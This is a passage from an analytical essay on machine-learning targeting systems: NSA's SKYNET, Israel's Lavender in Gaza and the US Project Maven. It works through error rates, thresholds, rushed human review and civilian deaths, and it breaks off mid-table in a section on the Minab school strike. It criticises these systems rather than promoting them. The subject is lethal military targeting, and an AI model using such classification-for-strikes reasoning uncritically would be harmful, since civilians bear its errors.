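One of the highest-ranked phones probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. According to the slides, it scored higher than any other phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The same slide labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and gives his number in a US database of suspected terrorists.

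Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and had received taped messages from him for broadcast. Peter Bergen, CNN's national security analyst, had known Zaidan for more than a decade and called him "a first class journalist". In a 2010 letter found after his death, bin Laden treated Zaidan as a wary subject treats a reporter, discussing a documentary Zaidan was planning and asking that he not interview bin Laden's family. By August 2026 Zaidan was media adviser to Syria's president (Eyon, 2026, *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch*).

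In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan described journalists as "some sort of go-between" for parties that don't talk to each other. Couriers are go-betweens too, and a reporter who travels to meet militants can leave a similar trail of calls and journeys. The analysts had asked for people who "behave similarly" to couriers, so the high score may have been correct by that criterion. If Zaidan's denial is true, the specification was at fault, and adding more couriers to the training data would not have fixed it unless some feature distinguished them from reporters.

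The slide also lists Zaidan as working for Al Jazeera, so a human reviewer had the information needed to question the result, but the analysts still presented the match among their findings. The Intercept infers from the database number that the government already had a file on him, which would have made the high score look like a success. The NSA has not explained why he was in the database. If it was because of his contacts and travel, the file and the score were not independent evidence.

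### Whether the scores led to strikes

In 2016 the computer scientist Christian Grothoff and the journalist J.M. Porup argued in Ars Technica that SKYNET may have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises their case: US drone strikes had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004, and the government had classified most of them as extremists, but they might have been innocent because the program's methods were unsound.

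No published document shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike. The dates also count against the broadest version of the claim, because the strikes had been going on for eight years when the analysts described their results as preliminary. It is more plausible that high scores led to surveillance, which then helped to identify targets. The Intercept reports that other leaked documents show the US identifying drone targets partly through metadata and phone tracking. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", though his remark does not show that SKYNET's scores were used.

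Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, arguing that SKYNET had put him on the government's "kill list" of people approved for lethal strikes. In June 2018, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in *Zaidan v. Trump* as speculation because he had not alleged that the US had targeted even one person on the SKYNET list. The judge ruled on Zaidan's allegations, without evidence of how the government chose its targets. The case continued for his co-plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported surviving five attacks in Syria. The government then invoked state secrets, which, according to the human rights group Reprieve, ended the court's review and allowed the government to avoid disclosing its allegations against Kareem.

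## Lavender: a machine-made list of suspected fighters in Gaza

Lavender is a targeting program that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham (2024) reports in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as possible targets. Abraham's sources describe bombing people in their homes because Lavender had flagged them, whereas no published document ties SKYNET, the NSA's courier detector, directly to a strike.

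The account rests on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with AI target generation during the war. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claim. In *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, it said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

### What the two sides dispute

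Both sides agree that Lavender exists. The IDF's paper *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* names Lavender, which marks people, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which marks buildings, as tools for analysts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. They disagree about whether Lavender predicts who is a militant and whether analysts checked its output before attacks.

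The best evidence on whether the military uses AI to predict who is a militant is footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The colonel described a tool that learns from lists of known militants and then finds people who resemble them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people make the final decisions. In Abraham's account, the colonel does not name Lavender, but the description is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI to make such predictions.

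The only evidence about checking is testimony on one side and written rules on the other. More testimony has appeared since 2024, but mostly through the same reporter. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not a second source. In *NAZA*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary of the same name, which draws on interviews with 24 soldiers. They had published some of that testimony in earlier investigations.

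The military has changed how it describes the film's witnesses. On 11 September 2026 the IDF objected that nobody could verify whether they had served at all. Two weeks later a military official said they had all worked in the first of seven targeting stages, according to i24NEWS's *IDF: 'NAZA' documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). By October the military was calling them junior intelligence personnel, as i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports. In both later descriptions, the military concedes that the witnesses served. If the official is right, they could know how names got onto a list but not how many names later stages removed. Some of Abraham's sources in 2024 claimed to have seen more, and one reported personally authorising the bombing of hundreds of homes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from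 the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

### From known militants to a score

Before this war, according to Abraham's sources, the military bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to confirm each one's rank, find the house and establish when the person was there. This was slow but feasible for a few dozen people. After 7 October, when militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. There were tens of thousands of them. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel did not know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

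Lavender filled that gap by analysing surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad (a smaller armed group) and searched for them in everyone else. If Israel had mostly tracked senior operatives, the known operatives may have been a poor guide to junior ones. The NSA faced a similar problem with its seven couriers, who may not have resembled the couriers it had not found.

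Nobody has published Lavender's list of features. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, which describes a similar system without naming Lavender, gives as examples sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. War weakens the last two as evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of militants and 4% of other people change phones within a few months in peacetime. A new phone is then ten times as common among militants. If bombing and displacement push both figures to 60%, a new phone no longer helps to tell the two groups apart. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war, sometimes giving them to relatives or friends. Human Rights Watch (2024) found more generally that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

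### What "operative" meant

Under the law of war, as the IDF summarises it, a person is a lawful target only if they belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or are taking a direct part in hostilities. Hamas also governed Gaza, so it employed many people who met neither condition.

A source who had worked with the military data scientists who trained Lavender told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely in the training data. They included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble. The source warned that once the software had learned that a civil defence worker's pattern of calls was typical of an operative, it would give high scores to other civilians with similar patterns.

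This is a failure of specification, and more data of the same kind would have made it worse. Civil defence workers are in contact with Hamas officials and respond to the same attacks as fighters, so they are some of the hardest civilians to distinguish from militants. If their records had been labelled as confirmed non-members, they would have given the software examples of the difference it needed to learn.

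Even people who used the system were unsure who counted as a Hamas operative. One source asked whether the term covers someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who left the group years ago. An analyst can examine such cases one at a time, but each training label must be yes or no, so whoever assigns the labels settles the question for everyone the software later scores. Abraham reports that a military data science team trained Lavender, but not who decided which people to label as operatives.

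### Where the 10% error figure comes from

Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists. The leaked SKYNET slides included no such direct check of precision.

If the figure held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged and 33,300 correctly. Suppose that the software scored 2.2 million people, which fits "most" of Gaza's residents. Then:

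- non-members: 2,200,000 − 33,300 = 2,166,700
- false positive rate: 3,700 / 2,166,700, or about 0.17%
- share of flags that were wrong: 3,700 / 37,000 = 10%

A developer could accurately say that the system wrongly flagged fewer than two civilians in a thousand, although one name in ten on the list was wrong. The rate is also low in large part because the civilians include many people, such as young children and most women, who would rarely resemble known militants. If 500,000 of the people scored were adult men (a round figure for illustration) and all the errors fell on them, the false positive rate among civilian men would be about 0.8%, more than four times as high, while precision would still be 90%.

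If the sample behind the 90% figure contained 300 people, chance alone would leave a margin of about three percentage points either way, or between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names on the full list. A larger problem is that it is unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as testing affiliation with Hamas, while B. said the other 10% were not in its military wing at all, which is a different standard. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training labels, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a success. The share of lawful targets would then have been below 90%, and a larger sample would not have revealed it.

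### Longer lists and lower precision

B. told Abraham that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". On days when too few people scored high enough, officers lowered the threshold for attack. B. said the size of the list "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is." At lower thresholds, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought bombs were wasted on them because they did not really endanger soldiers.

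The threshold is part of the specification because lowering it changes whom the army treats as a militant, without anyone retraining the software or rewriting a rule. Abraham's sources don't say which threshold was in use when staff checked the sample, or whether anyone repeated the check after the threshold changed.

A longer list is usually a less accurate one, because the added people have lower scores than those already on it. Suppose that a first list has 10,000 names, of which 95% are right (invented figures), and that it then grows to 37,000 names, of which 90% are right:

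| | Names | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| Added names | 27,000 | 23,800 | 3,200 | 88% |
| Full list | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |

Average precision falls by only five points, but the added names are wrong more than twice as often as the original ones. The last few thousand probably have a precision below 88%. If a wrongful strike again counts as nine times as bad as a missed target, the original list meets the 90% threshold on average, but the added names do not. Someone deciding whether to extend the list should therefore look at the precision of the names to be added rather than the average for the whole list.

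The true figures could be worse. Suppose instead that the staff drew their sample when the list had 10,000 names, 90% of those were right, and only 70% of the 27,000 added later were. Precision on the full list would be about 75%, with 9,100 people wrongly flagged, while officers still quoted an error rate of 10%. The army could have guarded against this with little effort by checking a few hundred of the new names each time it lowered the threshold.

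### Does Goodhart's law fit?

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a government ranks schools by exam results, teachers may drill pupils for the exam, which raises marks without teaching the pupils more. Alignment researchers often invoke the law because training pushes a system hard towards whatever its developers chose to measure.

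It fits the number of targets fairly well. The number of targets struck is a rough measure of progress in a war when officers nominate only people or places of military value. Once commanders demand a higher count, officers can raise it by nominating people of less military value. Abraham's sources describe this. One called the junior militants "garbage targets", and another added about 1,200 people to a tracking system without consulting anyone because the number of attacks had fallen.

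Goodhart's law fits Lavender's score much less well. Lowering a threshold changes who is on the list, but a score of 60 can still mean what it meant before. For Goodhart's law to apply, the link between score and membership would have to weaken under pressure, as it would if militants learned which habits raised their scores and gave them up. Abraham's sources don't report this. Precision would fall as it does in the table even if the score were perfectly calibrated and nobody tried to influence it. A fixed threshold and a fresh sample would therefore have helped more than a measure that is harder to game, which is the remedy for Goodhart's law.

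The law also assumes that those in charge wanted something the count did not measure. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, disputes this. He cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that the army's chief of staff told the cabinet about two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war. That total does not show how many came from Lavender.

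If Ben Daniel is right that the government wanted large-scale destruction, the count did not fail as a measure of the government's aims. Lavender would then be closer to Xinjiang's policing platform, which does what its owner wants. The military denies that large-scale destruction was the aim. The evidence for Goodhart's law is strongest further down the chain of command, among officers who had to meet a demand for targets and thought some of the results had little military value.

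### Review in 20 seconds

B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant the software had probably made a mistake. Officers often checked by listening to the person's voice. Nobody required them to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why Lavender had chosen the person. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

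At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check was also poorly suited to catching Lavender's errors. B. said that most of them came from militants handing their phones to someone else. Listening for a man's voice could catch a phone that had passed to a wife, but not one that had passed to a son or brother. It would also miss the other errors that sources described, such as flagging a man who had the same name and nickname as a militant.

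According to the sources, officers were instructed to treat Lavender's decision essentially as an order. That instruction would explain these reviews without automation bias, although experiments have since measured how readily people accept a machine's wrong label. The IDF says its directives require an analyst to examine every target independently. These accounts could both be true if units ignored the directives. A better display or an explanation of each score would have done little to help reviewers who had 20 seconds and no duty to question the result.

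Some of the sources defended this arrangement. One argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior militant, so it must accept some errors. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. has a point, since an angry analyst could well make more errors than Lavender did. That is a reason to use the software to propose names, but it does not explain why a calmer analyst could not have spent ten minutes checking each one.

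### What a better classifier would have changed

Much of the harm that Abraham's sources describe came after Lavender had produced a name. A program called Where's Daddy? tracked thousands of marked people and alerted an officer when one entered the family home. The army then bombed the house, usually at night. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and Abraham reports that it allowed more than 100 in some strikes on senior commanders. Three said it used only unguided bombs, which could bring down a whole building, on junior targets to save more expensive ones. The IDF replied that commanders assess every strike individually and that a clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided.

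An officer whom Abraham calls A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose that the army bombs 1,000 such houses and kills everyone inside. At 90% precision, it kills 900 militants, 100 wrongly flagged men and 10,000 other people, so 10,100 of the dead are civilians. A perfect classifier would have changed this surprisingly little:

| | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
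| 90% precision | 1,000 | 10,100 |
| Perfect classifier, wrong strikes cancelled | 900 | 9,000 |
| Perfect classifier, wrong strikes replaced with correct ones | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Eliminating every classification error would have prevented at most 11% of the civilian deaths, and only 1% if the army had replaced the wrongly listed targets with other militants. The 1% figure seems more realistic, because one source said another 36,000 targets were always waiting. By contrast, a limit of five civilians per strike would have ruled out all of these attacks. B. reported that when the army lowered the limit to five for a time, striking became "really difficult", because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. The army then raised the limit again.

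A limit works only if someone counts the people in the house. Abraham reports that software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had apparently left. If half had left, a house of ten people was counted as a house of five. Even when this estimate is right on average, it can be wrong for every house. If five of ten such families leave, the software estimates five people in each house, when five houses still hold ten people and the other five are empty. Where's Daddy? would have made the error worse because it selected houses to which the target had just returned, where the rest of the family was more likely to be home too. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

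The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* defends these calculations. It points out that Abraham's own sources said strikes were subject to an assessment of civilian harm, and quotes the cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott, who says such software can reduce harm by helping to choose the weapon and the direction of attack. The technology can do this, and estimating civilian deaths does not show that anyone wanted them. But whether the estimate protects anyone depends on the limit commanders set and the accuracy of the count. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports the film's opposing claim that the military routinely built mass civilian deaths into its targeting decisions. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock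 and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law.

Another error came from the delay between locating a target and bombing him. One source said that a target had been at home at eight in the evening, but the air force did not bomb the building until three in the morning. By then the man had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have prevented this, because the system had identified the right man. A second check of his location just before the strike could have prevented it.

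The army also reportedly stopped checking the results of strikes on junior targets, so officers did not know how many civilians had died or even whether the target had. This removed the last step of the targeting chain, assessment, which could have shown whether the 90% figure still held. The military denies ignoring strike outcomes or letting AI select targets, according to *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026).

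Abraham reports that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. His sources cited American pressure and a wish to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. They also said the tracking software had become less useful because most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed and most residents displaced. They did not cite Lavender's error rate as a reason.

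## Project Maven's image detectors in Somalia, Syria and Iraq

Project Maven, a US military program that began in April 2017, uses computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to find vehicles, people and buildings in drone video and satellite pictures. Its detectors label what a camera can see, unlike Lavender, which scored people on their behaviour. A label such as "vehicle" is much easier to check than "militant", but is a much weaker reason to attack.

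Most of the public evidence comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people. Reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) notes that the program has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Kraus also says insiders may sometimes have given Manson a curated view.

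### Detectors, platform and language model

A detector draws a labelled box round each object it recognises in an image, or in each frame of a video. Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early detectors often found an object in one frame and missed it in the next, so the markings flickered and distracted operators. The developers also had to choose between marking objects with a box and marking them with a solid blob. A blob could cover whatever a person was carrying on their shoulder, which would prevent an operator from judging whether it was a weapon.

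The Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that training a single detector could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Manson told The Wire China that the first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures in frustration. Commercial labellers did better, to varying degrees.

The Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the data analysis company Palantir, displays the detections. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the platform combines them on one map with other intelligence, such as radar and intercepted signals. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the map outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly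 forces, schools and hospitals in blue.

The yellow outlines amount to a queue of proposed targets. When a user selects one, the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or launchers that could strike it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 test in which the software proposed an old tank as a target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

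Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, came later. Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that these models speed up the steps around a decision rather than find targets in images. Staff can query the data in ordinary English, and the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections. An incorrect detection could therefore reach a commander in a written summary, without the image that would expose the mistake.

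The platform's developers counted six points in a targeting cycle that involved a person. A commander still orders the strike, but Manson, drawing on reporting from 2023 and 2024, told Hendrix that computers were replacing people at three of those points and that the person was becoming a supervisor at another.

### Accuracy in different places

Almost all the published accuracy figures come from Manson's reporting. The figure for deserts appears in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

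| Place or test | Reported performance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
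| Desert such as western Iraq | Can fall below 30% | Airwars |

These differences are an example of distribution shift. Detectors that had learned to pick out people against dusty yellow ground failed when people walked in front of green jungle. In Ukraine they failed on snow and on Russian tanks. The Maven team collected satellite images of the tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the detectors. The scores recovered, but only after a delay, which matters because an army most needs the detectors in the opening days of a war.

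An accuracy figure therefore applies to a detector in a particular place, and even "desert" is too broad a category. Bloomberg reported that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, yet Airwars reports some of the worst results in deserts. Both could be right, because weather can abruptly change how a desert looks, and one desert may look very different from another.

Some of the detectors' failures in Ukraine were specification problems. The detectors could not distinguish working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Both are tanks, but an army needs to find the ones that can fight and know which ones it has already destroyed. Training on more pictures of snow would not have fixed this unless the labels also recorded which tanks were wrecks.

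It's also unclear what "60%" measures. It could be the share of real objects that the detectors found or the share of detections that were right. The Economist's review adds a more informative figure: long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre. Suppose that a detector with this error rate also finds 80% of the tanks in an area of 100 square kilometres (the 80% and the numbers of tanks are invented):

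| Tanks in the area | Found | Wrong detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 44% |

Almost half of the detector's boxes are correct near the front line, but hardly any are in a quiet district, even though the detector performs identically in both areas.

No official accuracy figure for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. In 2023 Mark Munsell of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran Maven's detectors, said their actual performance was classified and "not good enough" (Via Satellite, *Despite Advances in AI Technology, it's Still Not 'Good Enough'*, 2023). CSIS writes that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no error rates. Manson told The Wire China that detectors for Chinese ships still fall short despite an enormous collection of images, and that a drop of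 sea spray on a lens can interrupt tracking. None of the published figures concern calibration.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The Pentagon started Maven because its drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. A detector that is less accurate than a person can still find more objects if it runs on all the video. Suppose the detector finds 60% of the objects in the video it processes, and analysts find 84% in the video they watch but have time for only a tenth of it. Of every 100 objects in all the video, the detector would find 60 and the analysts about eight.

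The best-known evidence for savings in staff comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps developed the platform through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using it matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said they had exceeded it.

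This comparison is between an exercise and a war, and no published account gives an error rate for either team. It is good evidence that a small team can process many targets, but not that it can check them equally well. Whitworth also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. One officer told Manson about approving detections in quick succession.

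Faster detection can also protect civilians. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. In 2021, a US drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team argued that adopting Maven faster would have saved them. That is speculative, since Maven might have detected the people without showing that they were civilians.

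Commanders can use the time they save to check each target or to attack more of them, and at least some of it has clearly gone into more strikes. According to CSIS, the US used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. CSIS maintains that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. But Manson, according to GZERO Media (2026), warns that people's ability to cross-check is eroding, and reports that language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

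### Civilian harm in Somalia

Maven's detectors reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, compares civilian harm before and after the detectors arrived.

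The comparison uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes from the two years before Maven's arrival and the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, and the last row is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
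| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes alone therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

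The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, which could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would still appear roughly one time in four.

Maven was meant to help the military find more targets, so it could have caused the extra strikes. But other changes would also have increased strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Strikes were also already increasing. Airwars recorded 29 in 2017, up from 14 a year under President Obama.

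The looser rules are the better explanation. They would have increased both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, with or without detectors. Maven also had little influence at first. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, so it can't have caused harm in the months when nobody was using it. They found it sometimes helpful only later.

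A stronger study would compare Somalia with a country where the US loosened its rules in the same way but did not use Maven. It would also separate strikes that began with a Maven detection from other strikes, which nobody outside the military can do. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the article that Airwars published, Shabibi notes that the number of strikes aided by Maven in Iraq and Syria remains classified. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise in deaths and concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. The data support that conclusion, but they are also consistent with Maven preventing some deaths while looser rules caused many more.

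Official casualty counts are no substitute. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids. The command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026), *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. It carried out 124 strikes that year, almost twice the previous record of 63 in 2019 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*).

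### The vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle. Both friends were killed, and Barakat lost his right arm.

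The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If this account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. The error, if the men were farm workers, as they appear to have been, was treating a vehicle near the raid as a threat. Higher accuracy would not have prevented that error, though a less sensitive detector might have left the men unnoticed. The same sensitivity had been valuable in Somalia, where Maven detected someone hiding in the bushes during a live raid whom no human screener had seen.

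In the six-step chain, a detection belongs to the "find" step, where a wrong flag wastes only some sensor time. Near Barisha, a detection led quickly to an attack. The public accounts do not include what else the commander knew or how long the decision took, so we cannot tell whether anyone had a realistic chance to identify the people in the vehicle.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

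On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for the strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said.

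*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an Independent article republished by Newswav, reports that a US review in late 2024 found the strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. His family had already received a letter of condolence, which did not explain how he died.

Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars treats the two statements as contradictory. Both could be true if nobody recorded which strikes used AI, but then the first statement would be almost no evidence that AI wasn't used in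 this one.

Even if Maven did propose the car, the detector may not have been at fault. It could have made a classification error by labelling the wrong object, or it could have correctly found a military target that al-Rawi happened to be standing near, in which case the failure was in not checking for civilians before the strike. These errors call for different remedies, but the military's reviews do not normally distinguish them. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the technology used in choosing the target.

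Without such a record, nobody can work out how many mistakes get past human review, because the published figure of 60% is consistent with very different error rates after review. Suppose Maven produces 1,000 detections, of which 600 are right, and reviewers accept all 600. If they also reject 360 of the 400 wrong ones, 40 of the 640 accepted detections are wrong, or about 6%. If they reject only 40 of the wrong ones, 360 of the 960 accepted detections are wrong, or about 38%.

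A useful record would link each strike to the detections behind it, the version of the detector that made them, the person who accepted them and any separate evidence. It would also keep rejected detections, so that investigators could see how often reviewers caught a mistake. Investigators would then need to establish the truth in a random sample of cases, since complaints from bereaved families reveal only some of the errors.

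Much of this seems feasible. Manson told Hendrix she had heard the argument that these systems could improve accountability, because they tag every piece of data and so let people trace a decision afterwards. Whitworth said in 2025 that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The military would have to include that disclosure in the record of each strike.

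## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were in session. US military records still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been separate from the base for about ten years. US forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets that day, but the school could have been among them without any computer vision model misreading an image.

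*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry's findings in late November. Public information about the strike comes mainly from satellite imagery, which outsiders can check, and from anonymous officials. There is strong evidence that the label was wrong, but much weaker evidence about AI's part in the strike. The US has not formally accepted responsibility, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary military assessment found it at fault. According to Just Security, no other country in the conflict is known to operate Tomahawks.

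Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final count of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported the highest, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. A letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published the same month gives at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. The prosecutor's count is probably the most reliable, because it lists the dead by role and an Iranian official had little reason to understate the toll. The count includes 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports describe a girls' school.

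### A label ten years out of date

The Washington Post (2026) and Amnesty International (2026) used satellite imagery to trace changes at the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what US intelligence knew about those changes.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Separate entrances appear | The Washington Post |
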